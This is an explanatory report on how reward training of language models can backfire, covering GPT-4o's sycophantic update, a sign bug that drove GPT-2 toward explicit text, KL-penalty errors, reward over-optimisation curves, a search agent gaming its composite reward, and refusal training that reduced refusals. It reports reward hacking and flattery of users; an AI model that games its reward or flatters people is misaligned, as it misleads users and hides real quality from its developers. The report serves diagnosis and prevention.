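# When reinforcement learning makes a language model do the opposite of what was intended

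## How reward training changes a language model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company wanted a more helpful assistant but got one that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

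In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, a procedure gives that output a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring outputs become more common. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the technique with enabling ChatGPT's success. Reinforcement learning usually does roughly what its users want, but in some documented cases it moved the model further from the designers' aim.

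A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, called the policy. Reward training moves probability from some responses to others.

### Stages of training and sources of reward

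Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then went on to text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

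Post-training is everything that happens between those two models. Lambert sorts it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. In preference tuning, it becomes more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer; the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, which is possible in areas such as mathematics. Training for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Two years later, training for Tülu 3 used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

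In imitation training, a language model learns to copy example answers. Reward training grades the answers the model itself writes, including bad ones, so it can make an answer less likely as well as more likely. This makes it more flexible than imitation, but the result also depends heavily on who or what does the grading.

In RLHF the grade comes from people, at one remove. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed paid labelers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best, having found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. For two responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the standard assumption is

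probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and training sets the scores so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of two points to 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new responses without further human work. The method worked well on simple tasks: after 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model's vivid descriptions to the original model's 86% of the time. But the labels were noisy. On a task about cheerful writing, two labelers chose the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

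A company with a product can also use ratings from its users, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says it combines many signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

The remaining source of reward is a program. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program compares it with the known solution. For a coding problem, a program runs the model's code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, is for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not want. It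 did use them for general questions, since no program can check whether advice is good. The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another AI model, so training described as using "human feedback" may involve few human judgments.

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, a number that training optimises in place of the quality the designers care about. Lambert argues that even a nearly perfect reward model only correlates with real usefulness, and with enough optimisation the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

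### The objective and its ideal solution

Chasing such a score without limit goes badly. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for positive sentiment and nothing else, it produced strings like "easily easily easily!". The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then tries to maximise

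average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each response sampled from the policy, we compute the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average of these values. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. Increasing the coefficient β strengthens the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to increase reward.

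This objective has an exact best solution, which Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 and which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later made the basis of a training method:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is just the number that makes the new probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and only two responses are possible. The reference model gives response A, which points out the flaw, 90% of the time, and response B, which praises the plan, 10% of the time. The reward model learned from raters who liked praise, so it scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies B's old probability by exp(2), about 7.4, and A's by 1. This gives 0.74 for B and 0.90 for A, so after rescaling, B's probability is 45%.

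It is worth checking that 45% really is the best the policy can do. Leaving the model alone earns an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty. Always giving B earns the full reward of 1 but costs 1.15 in penalty, for a net −0.15. The 45% solution earns 0.45, pays 0.20 and nets about 0.25. How far the ideal policy moves depends heavily on β:

| β | Factor applied to B | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|
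| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

The formula gives the intended result or its opposite depending on which response scores higher, regardless of whether praise was a good idea. If the scores had favoured A by the same margin, B would have dropped from 10% to 1.5% at β = 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 6 would have led to the same policy as 0 and 1.

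The formula also multiplies the probability a response already has. Had B started at one in a million, the same reward at β = 0.5 would have raised it to about seven in a million. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded small open models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do it reliably, after some forty steps with no progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it produced the line too rarely to get much reward. With partial credit, the researchers could teach behaviour that had almost no probability at the outset. But when rewards are all-or-nothing, a bad habit that training brings out probably already occurred at some low rate before training.

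Real training only approximates the ideal policy. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward function so they could estimate the optimum and compare their policy with it. After two million sampled continuations, the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Developers have also loosened the penalty. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version of the policy rather than from the original model. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so its values can't be compared directly across projects. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off entirely.

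### Advantage, GRPO and DPO

No algorithm can compute the ideal policy directly, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Reinforcement learning works from samples instead. The policy writes some responses, the reward source scores them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each, which is how much better or worse the response scored than expected for that prompt. It then changes the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, multiplied by the advantage, so a positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Even a response with a decent score can become less likely. If it scores 0.6 when the algorithm expected 0.8, its advantage is −0.2.

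Algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard, trains another large network to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a mathematics problem, the group size DeepSeek used for R1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. In the standard version, which gives one score to the whole answer,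 every token in a response gets the same advantage, so an irrelevant phrase in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that made the answer correct.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula that gives the best policy for a given reward and solved it for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression is substituted into the formula for human preferences, the prompt term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Developers can then compute the loss directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model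 currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends on the gap between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model, and does not fix the level of either. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, because in its basic form the pairs are fixed in advance and the model never generates responses for scoring as it trains. This report includes its failures because it derives from the same objective with the same penalty.

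### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a change in the targeted behaviour in the direction opposite to the designers' aim, measured against the model before training. For example, developers might take a model that refuses 60% of dangerous requests and train it to refuse more. If it then refuses 62%, the result is a shortfall, because the behaviour improved too little. If it refuses 90% but has become worse at arithmetic, the decline in arithmetic is a side effect, a change in something the training did not target. If it refuses 45%, the training has produced a reversal. The proxy reward will often not reveal a reversal, since it may well have risen throughout training, so someone has to measure the behaviour separately before and after.

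Whether an unwanted result counts as a side effect or a failure to achieve the aim depends on how the aim is stated. Some early chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, saying that killing is wrong. If the developers wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, this was a side effect. If they wanted it to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, it looks much more like a failure to achieve the aim.

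Training can produce the opposite of what was intended because of a fault in the code, the reward, or the way an update generalises. A fault in the code makes the computer optimise something other than what the designers specified. In 2019, for example, a flipped sign at OpenAI trained GPT-2 towards the text its raters scored lowest. When the fault is in the reward, the software raises the score as designed, but the score favours the wrong response, such as the praise for the weak business plan.

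The formula treats each prompt separately, which makes generalisation harder to see. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. This is often useful. DeepSeek's mathematics model went through reinforcement learning on questions from two English-language problem sets and improved on every benchmark in the evaluation, including the Chinese ones. But it can also raise the probability of unwanted responses that were never scored.

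## A flipped sign that trained GPT-2 to write the worst-rated text

Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph near the end of their 2019 paper. They were training the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations of passages from books. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 more, about a sentence. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. They were told to treat any continuation with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not choose it, however upbeat it was.

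Then a refactor, a reorganisation of the code that should have left its behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, describes the incident in almost the same words. Neither account shows the faulty code or gives measurements, so the explanation below is a reconstruction from a few sentences.

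### Why the text was fluent

The odd thing is that the output was readable. For a single continuation, the penalised reward that training should maximise is

total = score − β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

Each term can have the right sign or the wrong one, which gives four cases:

| Score | KL term | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| added | subtracted | natural text that raters like (the intended result) |
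| subtracted | subtracted | natural text that raters like least |
| added | added | gibberish |
| subtracted | added | gibberish |

When the KL term is added, the policy earns a bonus for writing what the reference model would almost never write. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the least likely token at any point has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257. With β at 1, a policy that always picks that token earns a bonus of at least 10.8 each time, or 260 over a whole continuation. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that its scores on the original model's text had a standard deviation of 1. A bonus of 260 would outweigh any difference in mood, so the sign of the score hardly matters.

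The published account fits the second row. Ziegler and colleagues remark that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This makes sense if "the reward" means the total rather than only the reward model's score, since negating the score alone leaves the penalty working. Negating the total subtracts the score and adds the KL term, as in the last row of the table, and would have produced a useless model. If the KL term also had the wrong sign inside the total, the two flips cancelled for that term, so the penalty worked normally while the score stayed negated. The result was a fluent model that wrote what the raters had most firmly rejected.

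This kind of mistake is easy to make. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but standard machine-learning software minimises a loss, so the programmer has to add a minus sign somewhere. The program still runs with an extra minus sign. In *Lecture 4* of the course accompanying his textbook, Lambert points out the leading minus signs in the losses of four common algorithms.

To see how far the flip can move a model, suppose only three continuations are possible (ordinary, cheerful and explicit) and β is 1. The formula for the ideal policy then contains a factor of exp(reward), or exp(−reward) if the sign is wrong.

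| Continuation | Starting probability | Reward | After correct training | After training with the flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 57.5% | 18.2% |
| Cheerful | 9% | 2 | 42.5% | 0.2% |
| Explicit | 1% | −6 | 0.0016% | 81.6% |

Correct training reduces explicit text to about one continuation in 60,000. The rule meant to keep explicit text out gave it the lowest score, which the flipped sign turned into the highest. The flip multiplies the weight of explicit text by exp(6), about 403, so explicit text dominates the output. The result is this extreme because the raters objected so strongly. If explicit text had scored −2, as far below ordinary text as cheerful text was above it, the flipped run would have raised it only to about 7%.

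The real model went further than 82%, and the penalty allowed it to. In the published runs on this task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 10. If a policy writes only one kind of text but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, its divergence is log(1/p), where p is the share of that kind in the reference model's output. A divergence of 10 corresponds to a share of about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run had the same setting, the policy could have written explicit text every time without exceeding that divergence, even if the reference model wrote such text only once in 22,000 continuations.

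### Why nobody stopped the run

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production, could have prevented the outcome by letting any labeler halt the training. This implies that labelers were reading the model's output while it trained, as they did in the paper's "online" runs. In those runs, the researchers sent the current policy's continuations to labelers and used their choices to retrain the reward model. OpenAI puts the delay between generating a sample and getting a label back at about 30 minutes, so a warning could have arrived during the run.

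The labelers had no way to stop the training, and they had to choose one of four continuations even if all four broke the instructions. Labeling more carefully would not have helped, because the more reliably the reward model gave explicit text the lowest scores, the more strongly the negated score favoured it. The copied summaries in the same paper, by contrast, came from the labelers' own shortcuts.

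The cord is a sensible idea, but it would protect only some runs. The same paper recommends replacing online labeling with batches, in which researchers collect labels, freeze the reward model, train the policy, and then collect more labels. Labelers would then see the new policy's text only after a round of training ends, so they could stop the next round but not the current one. When a program supplies the reward, there are no labelers to pull the cord.

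Automatic monitoring might have missed the problem too. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that practitioners watch the KL divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. If the reconstruction above is right, the divergence in this run would have looked normal. The reward curve may also have looked normal, if the program plotted the negated score that training was increasing.

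### Later errors in labels and penalties

In November 2023 the data company Argilla found a partial inversion in UltraFeedback, a public set of answers with grades and critiques from an AI model. Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers with the lowest grade, 1 or less, had been given high scores such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Those values would fit a rule that multiplied small scores by ten. Argilla's staff had sorted the preferred answers by score and found scathing critiques next to perfect marks at the top. They estimated that about 2,000 examples were faulty. Anyone who trained a model on preference pairs built from these scores was teaching it to prefer some of the worst answers in the set. Most of the pairs were sound, so the error probably made the model somewhat weaker without reversing its behavior. Argilla trained a better model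 by using the dataset's other ratings.

Errors in the KL penalty have been harder to see. In January 2025 a developer working on GRPO in Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, noticed that the training score went up while results on a mathematics benchmark seemed to suffer (vwxyzjn, 2025, *GRPO implementation update*). A first repair to the penalty left the divergence even higher. A comparison of four formulas for the penalty then suggested that none of them worked, but the developer realised that a missing setting had made every run use the same one. The corrected comparison showed that, with that formula, a larger β led to more drift from the reference model instead of less.

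Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain what goes wrong. Changing the policy's weights affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes it. Standard software treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only the change in the log-ratios, which averages to zero. Suppose the policy gives response A 60% and response B 40%, and a small adjustment moves probability d from B to A. The log-ratio of A rises by d/0.6 and that of B falls by d/0.4. Weighted by 60% and 40%, the two changes cancel, whatever the reference model's probabilities are. A penalty built this way does not pull the policy towards the reference model. It only adds noise to the training, and a larger β adds more. When Tang and Munos trained with this term alone in a small test problem, the divergence grew.

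The formula in the original GRPO papers pulls the policy back, but it isn't the intended penalty either. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice between responses, its gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The ideal solution is then different and suppresses bad responses much less. In the example with three continuations and the correct rewards, explicit text would fall from 1% to 0.12% instead of 0.0016%. Tang and Munos find similar mistakes in the pseudocode for GRPO, in Open Instruct and in TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) attributes these mistakes to a shared confusion between estimating the size of the divergence and estimating its gradient. Training depends on the gradient, which can be poor even when the formula estimates the size well.

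The harm depends on which penalty formula is used and where it is placed. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using two formulas and two places to put each. Only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gave a gradient that was correct on average. Training was then stable, and results were better both in mathematics and on college science questions outside the training material. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss, as Open Instruct had mistakenly done, made training unstable at several values of β. GRPO's formula caused a collapse when it was moved into the reward, but training stayed stable when it was in the loss, where GRPO has it, even though the gradient was incorrect. That stability may be why so many projects copied it without noticing anything wrong.

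These penalty errors weaken or distort the restraint on the policy but do not flip the sign of the reward, so they do not by themselves cause a reversal like GPT-2's.

### Testing the signs before a run

Simple tests would catch the cruder mistakes. A developer can give the complete reward function one cheerful sentence and one explicit sentence, at equal probabilities under both models, and check that the cheerful one gets the higher total. This would probably have exposed the GPT-2 bug in seconds. Testing only the penalty would have missed it, because two sign flips had cancelled out and left the penalty working.

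The penalty still needs its own test. The developer can keep a sentence fixed, raise the policy's probability of writing it and check that the total falls. But this checks only the penalty's value, and the Open Instruct formula would pass because only its gradient was wrong. Two short training runs at different values of β would reveal the fault, since the larger β should give the smaller divergence. To test the update itself, the developer can take one training step on a single response with a positive advantage and check that the response becomes more likely.

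A control run can show whether a reward has the intended effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used reinforcement learning to repair models that reasoned in Greek but often left out the final answer line the prompt requested. They set their success criteria in advance and trained a comparison model on random rewards. With the real reward, the share of answers missing the line fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the comparison model's share stayed about the same. A reward with a flipped sign should produce worse results than a random one, and a short run would often be enough to show this.

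Other bugs have less obvious symptoms. Lambert's list of silent ones includes attaching the reward to the wrong token and training on the padding that fills out short responses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes another in TRL's GRPO code. Under one setting, the code corrected the KL term with a single average for the whole response instead of a separate factor for each token. This biased the penalty, most of all in responses where that factor varied widely between tokens. No metric revealed the bug, and a contributor found it by reading the code. Even when the code is correct, the reward model can misjudge a response and flip the sign of its advantage, so that training moves the response's probability in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to solve this problem.

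## When the score keeps rising and the quality falls

A reward with the right sign and correct code can still misdirect training. At first the proxy reward and the true quality usually rise together, because most of what raises one also raises the other. Over-optimisation comes later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

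### Summaries that people stopped preferring

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect against human judgments. They trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. The method worked well at moderate strength. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

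To find the limit, the researchers took an earlier reward model, trained a series of policies against it with different KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

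In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most extreme policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 14 to 18 for the main policies. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", included some insults, and ended with "pls". The paper's appendix notes that such summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. But they are surely worse than what the model wrote before reinforcement learning, so this is probably a true reversal.

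Tests of the reward models suggest where this style came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human summaries. A reward model of the same size scored the altered version higher about two times in three. The over-optimised samples also tend to end in a plea for help. The reward models also undervalued brevity. When a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

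### The curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Asking people to judge every policy is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against the proxies. They could check the gold score at any point in a run at almost no cost.

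One of their examples is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They used best-of-n sampling, which involves sampling many answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. With 10 samples, the chosen answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. Results for single questions are noisy, however. With 30,000 samples, the chosen answer was about a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model isn't very reliable at scoring riddle answers either.

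Averaged over many questions, the results were smooth. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted them well:

true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The starting model's true reward is zero by definition.

The slope of this curve is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve comes back to the starting level when a = b log d, which means d = exp(a/b). That is e, or about 2.72, times the d of the peak. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the policy is back where it started at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak. The ratio is the same whatever a and b are, and so is the shape of the whole curve:

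| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain over the starting model, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 10 | −48% |

Over-optimisation starts at the peak, but a reversal starts only at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. At four times the peak's KL, a policy has lost more than a third of its improvement but is still better than the model it started from. The margin is smaller when measured in training steps. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If that continued, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700.

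The best test of the formula beyond the data used to choose it was for best-of-n sampling, where the fitted form is d(a − bd). The researchers chose this form using samples of up to 1,000 answers (a KL of about 6). Only then did they collect data up to 60,000 answers (a KL of about 10), which matched the prediction. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the later part, but they had chosen the formula after seeing the curves. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

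The crossing point is also sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at a KL of 7.4 and the crossing at 55. With b = 0.4, they move to 20 and 148. The crossing is at 7.4 times the peak's KL in both cases because of the formula, and that ratio is not a sound basis for planning a training run. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, because a more capable model might actively manipulate its reward, which theirs could not.

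The evidence for the rise and fall itself is stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and got half the error of a quadratic fit. Lambert also describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

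Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves of equal width. Then quality rises, on average, by one point for every two points of score, and never falls. For quality to fall, the error has to change as training changes the policy. For example, a reward model might correctly learn that longer answers are better among ordinary ones, then keep rewarding length when the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues expect that failures of this kind, on text unlike the reward model's training data, cause most of the decline.

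As the proxy models grew, the coefficient a stayed about the same and b shrank, so the true reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion one, but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, and at any given KL divergence the true reward was no better with the penalty than without it. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, so the question is still open.

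### A search agent that behaved well and answered badly

The score can rise while quality falls even without a learned reward model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is one practitioner's account of training on a few GPUs. One project trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as a search agent that answered factual questions by querying an index of Wikipedia. A program computed all of its rewards.

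Verma began by rewarding correct answers only. The agent improved and then stalled, often answering from memory when it should have searched. Verma then tried to teach it how to search by adding up five components, the last four with weights of their own:

reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

F1 measures how much the wording of the agent's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding compares the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. The other three are penalties for the number of searches, near-identical queries and malformed commands.

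The training score reached about 0.50, while average exact-match accuracy across several benchmarks fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that agree completely with the reference answer.

The book's text and figure captions place the split between reward and accuracy at step 1302, but its table lists 26.8% accuracy at step 500, and 19.9% accuracy with a score of 0.50 at step 1000. The table records a later breakdown at step 1302, when responses ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1416. The accuracy figures therefore belong to the earlier steps, and the agent was already getting worse well before step 1302.

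The table also conflicts with the text's claim that the agent learned to search a lot. At step 1000, the agent made about one query per question, with grounding at about 88%. That makes sense, since the reward penalized every search. The agent had probably learned to search once and build an answer from whatever came back.

It is unclear whether this was a reversal, because the timeline starts at step 500. The agent lost a quarter of its accuracy over the next 500 steps, but it may not have fallen below the untrained model's accuracy.

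### Making the other rewards depend on correctness

A small example with invented numbers shows how a sum can go wrong. The "other components" column combines grounding and the three penalties, and the last column uses Verma's repair, explained below.

| Answer | F1 | Other components | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, after one tidy search, in words from the passage | 0.3 | +0.8 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
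| Right, after several searches, one of them repeated | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Right and tidy | 1.0 | +0.8 | 1.80 | 1.58 |

The sum still gives its highest reward to the answer that is both right and tidy, but training can only compare answers that the policy writes. If it samples only the first two, their average reward is 1.0, so the wrong answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the right one −0.1, and training makes the right answer less likely. On questions the policy can't answer at all, nearly all the differences in reward come from the other components, so training on those questions mainly makes its answers tidier.

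Verma argues that changing the weights only moves the problem around, and changed the form of the reward instead:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other components)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The multiplier in front of the other components is a gate. It is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer now earns little or nothing for good manners. In the example, the right answer beats the wrong one by 0.93 to 0.44, and the signs of their advantages swap. Verma made the gate smooth so that a nearly right answer would still get some credit for good searching, which an on/off switch would deny it.

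The gate also switches off the penalties, so an answer with an F1 of zero gets a reward of zero no matter how many repeated searches and malformed commands came before it. In a later chapter on agents that use websites, Verma recommends always applying penalties for bad formatting and unsafe actions.

Another weakness is that when the agent rarely succeeds, the gate stays shut and the other components provide no training signal. *VeriGate* (2026) uses almost the opposite rule. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it rewards only correctness. When all the answers are wrong, it uses scores for the individual reasoning steps instead. These scores can't rank a wrong answer above a right one, because the group has no right answers. But on the hardest problems, the policy is again optimising a learned proxy.

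### How much the ablations establish

Verma tested the design with ablations, runs that each change or remove one part. Four concerned the structure of the reward and the training method:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 only | collapsed, with excessive searching; Verma stopped it at about step 600 |
| Simple sum, no gate | survived, but did worse |
| Gated, without Clip-Cov | survived, but progress was erratic |
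| Gate fixed at a constant | worst of the four |

Clip-Cov keeps the policy from settling too early on a narrow set of responses. Verma also planned to remove individual components, but those experiments provide little evidence. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

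The first result is evidence against rewarding only correctness. In the second, the simple sum survived, although the first run with a simple sum broke down. The later run apparently had Clip-Cov, so the lack of it may have contributed to the original breakdown. The fourth result is puzzling because multiplying the other components by a constant is the same as using a simple sum with different weights, so either the weights or chance must have a large effect.

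Verma rates the evidence from all four as strong, but the book's own chapter on statistics suggests otherwise. There, Verma puts the standard deviation between repeated runs at about 5 percentage points, and calculates that detecting a 5-point difference between two designs would take about 16 runs of each. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 6.9 points, the size of the search agent's decline, would take about eight runs of each. The ablations appear to use one run per variant.

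The measurements are uncertain as well. Early in the project, Verma chose between versions of the agent using about 36 questions per benchmark. Two later evaluations of the best version, with 500 questions per benchmark, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why they differ. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The book's main results also leave the value of the gate unclear, because they list the same scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, for both the gated agent and a separate run that tested a rewritten description of the search tool.

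So the arithmetic of the gate is sound and the decline is plausible, but one author's runs aren't enough to show how much the gate helps. Mathematics provides better evidence that adding a correctness reward is no safeguard. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes training a policy on scores that a fixed, learned reward model gave each reasoning step. The policy almost entirely stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. When a reward for correct answers was added to the step scores, accuracy was still only 4.0%. Some of that loss may come from correct answers that the checker couldn't find because they weren't boxed. When the researchers based the reward on correctness alone and used the same reward model only to estimate the expected reward, accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

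## Training to refuse that made models refuse less

Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect when the code is correct and the labels favour the right behaviour. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two open chat models to refuse dangerous requests. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Google's Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

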